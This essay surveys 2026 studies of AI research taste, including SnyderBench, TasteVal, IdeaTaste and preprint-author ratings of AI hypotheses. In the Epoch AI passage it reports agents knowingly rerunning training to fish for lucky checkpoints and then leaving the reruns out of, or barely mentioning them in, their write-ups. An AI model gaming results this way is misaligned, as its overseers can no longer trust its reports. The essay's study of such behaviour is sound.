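The results are better evidence of how well humans and AI systems predict what will work, and of their experimental taste, than of how well they choose questions. Ideas scored lower when their methods failed, even though a method that fails can still have been worth testing. Scores before and after an idea was carried out were also only weakly correlated on most measures, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. Expert ratings of untested human and AI proposals are therefore a poor guide to results.

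### Newer models and cheaper tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with models from 2026, but experts prefer the proposals of newer models. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons from 105 computer scientists. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, scored 464 Elo points above GPT-4o, which is about as old as the model Si and colleagues used. Under the standard Elo formula, GPT-5.1 would win about 94% of comparisons between the two, counting a tie as half a win.

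The ranking includes no human ideas and nobody carried out the proposals, so it can't show whether newer models' ideas hold up better. The best-rated proposals contained formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans, while the worst read like abstracts. Detail makes a proposal easier to carry out, but it may also make a weak idea more convincing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did include human work in a blind review. AI proposals scored below papers published in 2026, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation.

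AI agents could make it much cheaper to repeat the execution study. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), GPT-5 carried out ideas from several models for two machine-learning tasks, and between 42% and 78% of them ran successfully. But for one task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when it carried them out itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 did, so such tests partly measure how well the executor understands the idea. They are also easiest to run on tasks with a score to improve, where someone has already chosen the goal.

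### What preprint authors thought of AI hypotheses

All these ratings come from computing, where people can try out an idea in weeks. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists in other fields to judge AI hypotheses about their own research. The study started with 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. About two-thirds were in biology, a fifth in medicine and the rest in social science and chemistry.

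For each preprint, a language model extracted the puzzle the authors were trying to solve, its background and their hypotheses. In one example, the puzzle is why borrowers repay small group loans, where every member is responsible if one defaults, more reliably than similar people repay individual loans. The authors hypothesized that members watch and pressure one another. Bao and colleagues discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to giving away the authors' answer, then gave the rest to 26 models and asked for hypotheses.

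They invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 (6%) took part and 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each scientist scored five hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. Participants resembled the other invitees in age, publications, citations and past work involving AI, but people with strong feelings about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

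The models dated from 2024 and 2025. Nineteen answered directly, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two could also search the web. The models that answered directly tended to produce similar hypotheses for the same puzzle, whichever company had made them. Reasoning models covered a wider range, and their ideas differed from one another's and from the scientists'. Bao and colleagues measured how much the hypotheses differed using software that places sentences with similar meanings close together, which doesn't assess whether the hypotheses were good.

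The scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed even fewer, including those that could search the web. A null hypothesis states that something has no effect, or that two things are unrelated. For the group loans, it might be that shared responsibility makes no difference and that lenders choose more reliable people for groups. Bao and colleagues think the models proposed fewer because journals seldom publish null results, so the models' training data contains few of them. Scientists can also learn from failed experiments that nobody writes up.

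This gives some support to Thomas Wolf's worry that models fill gaps in existing knowledge when they should be challenging it. But the scientists' hypotheses came from finished preprints, and some of the scientists may have stated a null hypothesis only after finding no effect. Nobody told the models to consider null hypotheses, either. One extra instruction might fix much of the shortage, which would then reflect the models' default behavior more than a limit on what they can come up with.

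### What the authors preferred

Authors were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, a hypothesis that was 0.1 closer to the author's scored about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but about 0.3 lower for novelty. Willingness to adopt it rose by 0.13 points more than the quality ratings could explain. This could be vanity, or the authors may have had good reasons for choosing their own hypothesis that also applied to similar ones.

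They also preferred safe ideas. Each extra point of probability raised willingness to adopt by 0.31 points, while each extra point of novelty raised it by 0.12. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, especially in social science, although they rated the quality of the ideas about the same as other scientists did.

AI hypotheses in social science got the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because social scientists disagree about basic interpretations, which leaves models no consensus to imitate. Another possibility is that puzzles in biology narrow down the plausible answers more than those in social science do. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar weakness in economics, where AI-written papers scored 2.23 standard deviations below human ones on the quality of their ideas, but only 0.90 below on execution.

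### Models as judges of ideas

Asking scientists for thousands of ratings is expensive, so developers often use AI models as judges instead. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions as the scientists, and none had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The models scored nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale.

The scientists' ratings were noisy too, so a correlation of 0.35 is less bad than it looks. If one author's rating is about as reliable as one of the Norwegian grant reviews, even a judge that knew the true merit of every hypothesis would reach a correlation of only 0.42 to 0.54. But noise doesn't fully explain the low correlation, because a reward model trained on the survey's ratings predicted the scientists' preferences better than existing judges did.

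Bias towards AI writing is a more serious problem. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, compared one-page plans by AI and humans for eight research projects. Four human reviewers gave the AI plans an average of 3.51 out of 5 and the human plans 3.52. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones. Both models correctly identified the origin of all 32 plans, so they could have been responding to the style.

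A weaker form of the bias also appears when people write proposals with AI help. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored these proposals 0.18 points higher than those that people wrote together without AI. When human reviewers scored them, their scores for the two groups differed by only 0.04 points.

Model judges may also mistake an unusual description for a novel idea. *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 AI ideas with papers published later and found that the ideas a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match a paper (correlation −0.29). The judge may have been wrong, or researchers may avoid the most novel ideas, as the preprint authors' preference for safe hypotheses would suggest.

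### Null claims in 39 million papers

Bao and colleagues also looked for signs that AI is already making null findings rarer. They used a classifier to look for null claims in the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained none. This share had been falling, perhaps because more researchers were registering their hypotheses before collecting data. It rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially in medicine, where AI is more common. Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models.

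The timing suggests a link to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT probably didn't choose the hypotheses of medical studies published in early 2023, because such studies had usually begun long before it existed. It could have helped to write the abstracts, and might have left out null results or worded them in a way that the classifier missed. The early part of the rise is therefore better evidence about how scientists report their results than about which questions they ask.

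Other things also changed in those years, including the mix of medical research after the pandemic. The analysis compares two fields before and after a date, and doesn't show which authors used a language model or what they used it for. Its detector finds papers that study AI or use it as a method, but not those whose authors asked a chatbot for ideas without saying so. A more convincing study would compare scientists who used AI to form their hypotheses with similar scientists in the same field and year who didn't.

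Bao and colleagues added a simulation in which heavy use of AI reduces what a field learns. But they assumed that AI suppresses null results, so the simulation can show how much harm that would do, but not whether it is happening.

### How much of the question people supplied

In all these comparisons, people had done some or most of the work of posing the question before the model started.

| What experts rated | What people supplied | What the model added |
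|---|---|---|
| Prompting ideas, 2024 | One of seven topics, and the requirement to propose a prompting method | A specific problem, a method and an experimental plan |
| Hypotheses for preprint authors | The puzzle and its background | A possible answer |
| Physics plans | The title, background and goal | Steps, tools and a timetable |
| Computer science proposals in *Ideation Arena* | The titles and abstracts of papers that a published paper had cited | A gap in that research and a method to fill it |

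In the clearest case, the survey of preprint authors, someone had already noticed that group loans have better repayment rates and decided the reason was worth finding out. The models proposed answers, much as the Google system did when José Penadés gave it his team's question. Proposing a hypothesis is creative work, and a good one can turn a broad question into one a study can answer. But the survey can't show whether a model would have noticed the puzzle, or chosen it over the thousands of others in economics.

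*Ideation Arena* left more to the models, which had to find an unsolved problem themselves. But the reading list came from researchers who had already settled on a question, and their choice of papers contains clues about it. However, Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's ranking and how closely its proposals resembled the researchers' own paper, so the models didn't do well simply by working out the question.

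A fairer test of problem selection would give scientists and models only a field, and ask each for a question and why it is worth answering, without a method. Expert ratings could then show which questions appeal to people who know the field and decide what gets funded. But experts who prefer probable answers close to their own would tend to mark down a question that departs from current thinking. To find out whether they were right, someone would have to fund research on a random sample of the questions.

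## Tests that separate research judgement from technical skill

Funding a random sample of questions would be slow and expensive, and a disappointing result could still come from a dull question, an unsuitable experiment or faulty code. Most tests of AI research can't separate these causes either, because an agent picks an approach, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper, and then someone gives all of it a single score.

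Technical skill can also hide poor judgement. Suppose one in ten of an agent's ideas works, but it codes fast enough to try ten in a week. It has a 65% chance of at least one success. A slower agent with better judgement, whose ideas work one time in five but which can try only three in a week, has a 49% chance. If the test counts only the best result, the agent with worse judgement is more likely to win, and its score will rise whenever its developers improve its coding.

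Anthropic's TASTE avoids this problem by having models choose between written proposals, but it has to rely on expert opinions of work nobody has done. Other researchers in 2026 tried to hold one ability fixed while another varied. They had graders judge a proposal's question separately from its design, gave every contestant the same programmer, or supplied the question themselves and watched what an agent did with it.

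### Grading the question apart from the design

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) describe a test they call SnyderBench. They named it after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who was Hall's doctoral advisor and has often written papers with him.

Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose causal studies of American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a research design that could answer it. The models first read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals.

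Graders compared each AI proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models. The others were doctoral candidates in American politics, whom Hall and Myers chose because they did not know Snyder's work well. For each pair, the graders decided which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important in American politics. They made the second judgement as if nobody knew the answers yet, so that Snyder's older questions would not look dull just because he had answered them decades ago.

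The table's 9% figure for GPT-4 comes from Hall and Myers. The other exact figure and the results on questions come from *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a news report on the test.

| Models | How often they beat Snyder on design | How often they beat Snyder on the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | Not above 50% |
| Others released before 2026 | Almost all below 50% | None above 50% |
| OpenAI models from 2026 | Almost all above 50%, up to 93% for GPT-6.2 Astra | None above 50% |
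| Anthropic models from 2026 | Almost all above 50%, though the newest trail OpenAI's | Only Fable 5.1 significantly above 50% |

Early models usually compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. These states differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the policy's effect. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is affected, much as a random draw would. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether holding office helps a politician win the next election can compare candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost.

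This is a large improvement, but "better than Snyder" probably overstates it. Standards for causal evidence have risen since he wrote his older papers, and treating the answers as unknown doesn't correct for that. He also had to work with data that existed, whereas a proposal can depend on records that nobody kept or on a rule that officials ignored, and a grader who sees only the proposal may not notice. Si and colleagues found that ratings of AI proposals in computing fell sharply once people carried out the proposals, and nobody has carried out the ones graded here.

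The comparison of questions disadvantages the models for a different reason. It sets Snyder's highly cited papers, the best-known work of a long career, against every usable attempt by the models. A typical political scientist might well lose to Snyder too, but none took the test. Hall and Myers would like to compare the models' ideas with ones Snyder has not yet published, which would be fairer on both design and question.

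The instructions may have made the questions worse as well. Natural experiments are rare, and many can answer only narrow questions. A model that starts with a clean natural experiment and then finds a question to fit it will tend to do well on design and badly on the question. This could explain why GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best on design, did worse on questions than some less capable models. Hall and Myers could test this by asking the models for questions alone and having a single model design all the studies.

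### When graders disagree about questions

The human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. That might seem to make the win rates meaningless, but graders can share a preference that is too weak to show up when two of them judge the same pair. If each grader independently picks Snyder's question 60% of the time, two graders will agree on

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the pairs, which is hard to tell from a coin toss. Yet over several hundred comparisons, the models' win rate of 40% would be clearly below half. The same calculation for a 93% win rate, which GPT-6.2 Astra achieved on design, gives 87% agreement.

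If the graders shared no preference, every model would score about 50%, including GPT-3.5. So if most models really are worse than Snyder at choosing questions, the graders must have shared some preference, though it may have come partly from the AI graders, whose judgement of ideas often differs from scientists'. Fable 5.1's result is less secure, because one of the 19 models tested could look significantly better than Snyder by luck, and each model's score depends on only about 14 proposals.

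Hall and Myers suggest, among other explanations, that the models may not yet have learned what makes a question important in political science. If so, better training should close the gap, and experienced political scientists should agree with one another more than doctoral candidates do. In the Norwegian grant reviews, however, specialists disagreed more than other reviewers, which gives some reason to doubt the second prediction.

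Perhaps instead political science is too varied for the quality of a question to be a meaningful idea, so the models have no standard to meet. Few political scientists could believe this and still advise their students against dull topics. If it were true, AI could never be reliably better than people at choosing questions, but Snyder would also be no better at it than a first-year student, and humans would have no ability here that machines lack.

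Hall and Myers also ask whether a good question might be what the economist Alex Imas calls a relational good, something people value because a person made it. For example, a letter from a friend is worth more than the same words from a machine. If research questions are like this, Snyder's question would be worth less if a machine had asked it, and no advance in AI could change that.

SnyderBench can't provide much evidence for this idea, because the graders didn't know who had written the proposals. They could have favoured a question because a human wrote it only if they had guessed its origin from the style. Their disagreement isn't evidence for the idea either, since people can agree that an original painting is worth more than an exact copy. A better test would label the same proposals "human" or "AI" at random. If the label changed the scores for questions but not for designs, that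 would give the idea some support, although prejudice against AI could produce the same result.

A weaker version of the claim seems more plausible. A question can matter because researchers are already arguing about it, or because the person asking will stay to defend the answer and follow it up. A condensed proposal leaves this out, for Snyder's papers as well as the models'. But if an AI system took part in such arguments, its questions could matter in this way too, so the difference would not be permanent.

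### Giving everyone the same programmer

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experimental taste by the experiments' results, whereas SnyderBench graded experimental designs without running them. Jaffe and Sherburn's organisation, P-Zero Research, created eight machine-learning tasks, including choosing data to train a language model, predicting human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. It keeps the tasks secret so that no model can train on them.

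Each contestant, whether a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports the results. It is not told whether a person or a model sent the request. The contestant uses the report to design the next experiment, and this continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. The final score comes from test data that the contestant never sees.

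Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent four to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

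compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed ÷ processor hours the model needed

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a score divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. When a model finishes with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

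Of 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost an average of $282 per attempt, including processor time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs between tasks by a factor of ten or more. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since then.

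Final scores have improved much more slowly. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1, they have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both trends can be true because each extra hour of processor time adds less to the score than the one before. Suppose that each doubling of processor time adds 0.1 to anyone's score. A model that finishes at 1.1 reached the expert's score of 1 in half the time, so its multiplier is 2. At 1.2, its multiplier is 4. A steady, modest rise in final scores therefore appears as a multiplier that keeps doubling. The multiplier is useful for estimating how much processor time a laboratory would save, but it exaggerates how much the solutions have improved.

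Models reached these scores despite some poor habits. The best human contestants first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

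Neither the models nor the experts invented a new method. An AI classifier labelled 540 of the models' chosen solutions, and most of the better ones combined published methods in a new way. Of the experts' solutions, 72% were new combinations, 20% were standard recipes with adjusted settings and 8% were methods they had changed structurally. Forty hours on one processor is probably too little for anyone to invent something fundamentally new.

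Using the same programmer for everyone may not entirely remove technical skill from the test. Opus 4.8 might interpret experiments described by other Claude models more accurately than those described by people or by OpenAI's models, and the winner was a Claude model. Splitting the work seemed to do no harm, since Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did everything itself and 0.84 when it had to send its experiments to a second copy.

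The larger limitation, which Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, is that they chose the problems, so no contestant had to decide what was worth studying. Hall and Myers nonetheless cite the test as evidence that AI's ability to direct its own research now exceeds that of experts. Contestants also knew what counted as success, and scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes. TasteVal is strong evidence that models have good experimental taste when feedback is quick and clear.

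In one of their extra experiments, they hid the scoring method and the scores for four of the tasks, so the models had to decide for themselves how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop, and the experts had been able to see their scores, so the lower figures understate the models' ability. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score badly. Choosing a measure of success is part of what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem, and the newer model seems to have been better at it here.

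### When people set the question

Another way to find out where agents go wrong is to give them a question that people have already answered well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training on text that would beat a strong existing method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

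Epoch AI compared the two models' results with SDPO, a human method that neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO to fix a weakness in training with verifiable rewards, where a model normally gets a single number for each attempt, even when an error message explains what went wrong. SDPO turns that text into a much more detailed training signal, without a separate model as a teacher.

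Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol achieved at most 35% of it, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make the method look better, and according to the records, they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

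This seems to have been partly a failure to have a good idea. The agents knew what to improve, but they still had to find a narrower question, such as whether training was wasting the information in error messages. Carrying out a known idea was also an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which Epoch AI tested later, had apparently seen the SDPO paper in training and still didn't match it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

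The standard was also high, because SDPO is a single method chosen after its inventors had shown that it worked. No other human researchers attempted the task with the same resources, and many of them would probably have failed as well. The inflated results are more worrying, because someone who can't tell a real improvement from a lucky run has no reliable basis for choosing the next experiment.

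In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to maximise. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a tabular model was trained on. The researchers behind each paper wrote out their question without hinting at an approach, then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

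The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model and separate credit for experiments. The reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A lack of technical skill wasn't the reason for the low scores. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software running them. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

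The agents' first hypotheses were less of a weakness than the way they tested them. Both reviewers thought the hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and the persona paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But the agents used small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped promising ideas after weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction in the remaining 110. Its paper argued that no such detector could exist, a conclusion its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

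The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the most serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all about equally. They usually responded by adding caveats or making a smaller claim. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

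Opus 4.8 did much better on TasteVal, where its multiplier of 0.84 put it close to the best experts. The two tests used different settings, and two papers are a tiny sample, but the contrast suggests that Opus 4.8 lacked a way to tell good work from bad when nobody supplied a score. Strategic taste depends on that ability even more than experimental taste does, because a scientist has to judge a question before there are any results. In computer science, however, Zhong and colleagues found that models matched researchers better on broad directions than on concrete approaches, roughly the reverse of the SnyderBench result.

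The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this could have affected how they did the study. To check whether the software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol used more realistic data but made no new contribution either. It spent most of its money trying out hypotheses and had little left when it began a larger test of one.

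The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got stuck on their early conclusions. The rules may have contributed, because an agent had to submit a paper on the question it was given. A scientist whose first approaches had all failed could have switched to a better question suggested by those failures, as Alon describes.

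## How the range of AI ideas compares with what scientists study

Most of these tests judge one proposal or project at a time, which can miss a weakness that appears only when many AI systems choose questions at once. Suppose five teams are working on the same problem. One approach has a 30% chance of succeeding, and four others have a 20% chance each. Every team would be right to consider the first approach its best bet. But if all five take it, and repeating it adds nothing, the chance of solving the problem stays at 30%. If each team takes a different approach, it rises to

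1 − 0.7 × 0.8⁴ = 71%

A set of ideas can therefore be poor even if each idea in it looks sound. Scientists can crowd into the same approach without AI, as vaccine researchers did when they favoured DNA over mRNA. AI could make this worse, because many laboratories may consult the same few models.

### Comparing 90,000 proposals with a year of papers

The largest comparison of this kind is IdeaTaste, which Zhong and colleagues released in November 2026. They gave AI agents the literature through 2025 and checked whether the agents proposed what researchers published in 2026. The test covers four areas of computer science: machine learning systems (making models cheaper and faster to train and run), code generation, world models (programs that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. In each area, the agents could search between 30,000 and 95,000 older papers. Zhong and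 colleagues compared the agents' proposals with the 1,136 to 5,188 papers published in that area from January to August 2026.

Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. For each proposal, an agent had 20 steps to search, take notes, draft and submit, and could read abstracts but not full papers. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026. Two, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, finished training before 2026 and so could not have seen any of the papers used for comparison.

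Zhong and colleagues first compared the works that the agents and the researchers cited. They measured the similarity of two reference lists as the number of works the lists share divided by the number of distinct works across both. Two lists of 20 that share five works score 5/35, or 14%. They found the closest 2026 paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each 2026 paper, then combined the two average similarities so that a set of proposals covering only a small part of the literature could not score well.

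For ideas, a language model summarised every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Software then retrieved the five proposals most similar to each 2026 paper, and another model judged, heading by heading, whether any of them was substantially the same. The paper's score is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if at least one of the five proposals matches the paper under heading i, and 0 otherwise. pᵢ is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading, and a match counts for more when pᵢ is smaller. In machine learning systems, 28% of human papers share their problem with another paper, but only 4% share their approach. A match on the problem therefore has a weight of 1.8, and a match on the approach 4.6.

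Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another and called the result the human level. This level is low because researchers seldom have the same idea. It averaged 12.3% for ideas and 18.6% for citations across the four areas. The AI proposals averaged 2.2% for ideas and 4.8% for citations, about 18% and 26% of the human level.

The human level is a demanding standard. Each 2026 paper could match any of the thousand or more others in its area, whereas a set of AI proposals usually contained 300. This difference in size mattered little. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged some AI sets until they had as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times the original number, the scores rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. But researchers could also respond to models and papers released during 2026, and some matching papers probably came from the same laboratory.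 A better comparison would have researchers write proposals from the 2025 literature alone, but no researchers did this.

### Problems and approaches

An AI proposal can address the same problem as a paper but take a different approach. Some language models use only a few of their many components, called experts, for each word, and fetching an expert from slower memory takes time. One 2026 paper retrained the part of the model that picks the experts, so that it would reuse those already loaded. A proposal from Qwen3.8-27B instead suggested leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need, so that a program could fetch them early. A second Qwen3.8-27B proposal matched the paper's approach.

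Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI agents struggle mainly with turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach, more than with finding directions to work on. They break this down for two models. The figures below are the percentages of 2026 papers with a match under each heading, averaged over the four areas and, for the models, over four sets of instructions.

| Heading | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
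|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Both models matched problems far more often than approaches, but so did the human papers. Llama 4 Scout reached 26% of the human level on problems and 31% on approaches, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 8% and 5%. By this measure, only DeepSeek was weaker on approaches than on problems, and both models were far below the human level on problems too. This reduces the apparent conflict with SnyderBench, where models did better on design than on questions.

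The headline figure of 18% is also a weaker measure of problem choice than it seems. In machine learning systems, the approach and research plan account for about 73% of the score's weight. If every 2026 paper had matched a proposal in problem and motivation but not in approach and plan, the score would have been only about 26%.

These figures depend on the model that judged the matches. Three people checked 40 pairs, and the majority agreed with the model on 87.5% of them for problems and approaches, 72.5% for research plans and 70% for motivations. About half of those pairs were matches. Matches are otherwise rare, so a few false ones could noticeably change a score as low as 0.2%.

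### More guidance and more agents

One group of agents was told only its area. A second group was also given a topic, and a third was given the area and a list of its most common tasks and methods in 2025. A fourth group received topics and could read proposals that other agents had written in an earlier round.

This guidance strongly affected how varied the agents' proposals were. In automated research, the 2026 papers covered 200 kinds of task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as there were papers, but without further guidance its proposals covered 34 of these tasks. Nearly half of their task labels were for testing AI agents or checking scientific claims. Providing the list of common tasks raised the number only to 37. Assigning topics raised it to 106, and providing both topics and earlier proposals raised it to 155.

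An agent's narrow range of topics is partly a default that a simple instruction can change. But covering more topics did not bring the ideas much closer to people's. The idea score was 1.8% for agents given topics and earlier proposals, and 1.7% for agents given neither. Even the widest set of ideas covered only about half of the task and method combinations in the human papers, with common combinations weighted more heavily.

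The AI proposals also varied less than the human papers in the kind of contribution they made. At least 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals were for new methods, in every area and with every set of instructions. Researchers also publish benchmarks, theories and studies of how existing systems behave, and someone has to decide when a field needs one of those more than another method.

Seeing the papers in training doesn't seem to have helped the models. The four models from 2026, which might have seen some of the papers, reached 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data ended in March 2026, did about equally well relative to the human level on papers from before and after that date.

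### Proposals that matched nothing

A proposal that matches no 2026 paper could be a good idea that researchers overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without telling them which were which. Half of each group had a match in the other.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the unmatched proposals averaged 38 overall, compared with 39 for the matched ones. The unmatched proposals scored lower on feasibility (61 against 66) and expected success (47 against 54). Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

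The evidence for that is weak. The difference in expected success is less than a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale, and each group received only 96 reviews. The larger gap between unmatched proposals and human papers is also hard to interpret, because the reviewers read abstracts, and a published abstract usually reports that the method worked. The source was not well hidden either, since reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated but only 39% of the papers.

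Rare successes are also hard to detect from averages. If one unmatched proposal in 50 opened a new field, the set would be extremely valuable even if the other 49 were useless. Someone would have to carry out many of the proposals to find out. At least in automated research, the DeepSeek proposals overlapped less with the earlier literature than the 2026 papers did, so they were not simply repeating old work.

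Matching human ideas was a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had the lowest overall rating of the six models, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models that matched the fewest, had the highest, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Vague proposals may be easier to match. With only 16 rated proposals per model, the ranking is uncertain, but it does not suggest that models with higher matching scores have better taste.

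### A preference for connecting things

Another study, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), gave models the earlier papers that human researchers had apparently built on. It started from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea, split it into a motivation and a method, and identified the earlier papers that had most directly shaped it, about six on average. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea.

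GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, also sorted all the ideas, including its own, by motive and method. There were seven motives, each a kind of gap that made a study worth doing, and seven types of method. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

Only 12.1% of the human ideas were motivated by connecting separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas across the nine models. Combining existing approaches was also less common as the main method in human ideas, at 5.1%, than in AI ideas, at 22.5% to 38.7%.

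To measure how widely ideas spread over the categories, Chen, Zhao and Cohan use normalised entropy. This is the entropy that measures uncertainty about hypotheses, applied to the shares of ideas in each category and divided by its largest possible value:

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ÷ log₂ k

Here, pᵢ is the share of ideas in category i, and k is the number of categories. The result is 1 if the ideas are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall into one category. With two categories, a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47. The table shows the calculation for the ideas from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

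| Motive | Share of ideas | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting separate lines of research | 52.2% | 0.49 |
| Explaining why something happens | 26.2% | 0.51 |
| Reducing failures or risks | 9.5% | 0.32 |
| Supplying missing measurements or evidence | 4.7% | 0.21 |
| Resolving a puzzle or contradiction | 3.3% | 0.16 |
| Dropping unrealistic or narrow assumptions | 2.6% | 0.14 |
| Overcoming a shortage of money, data or time | 1.6% | 0.09 |

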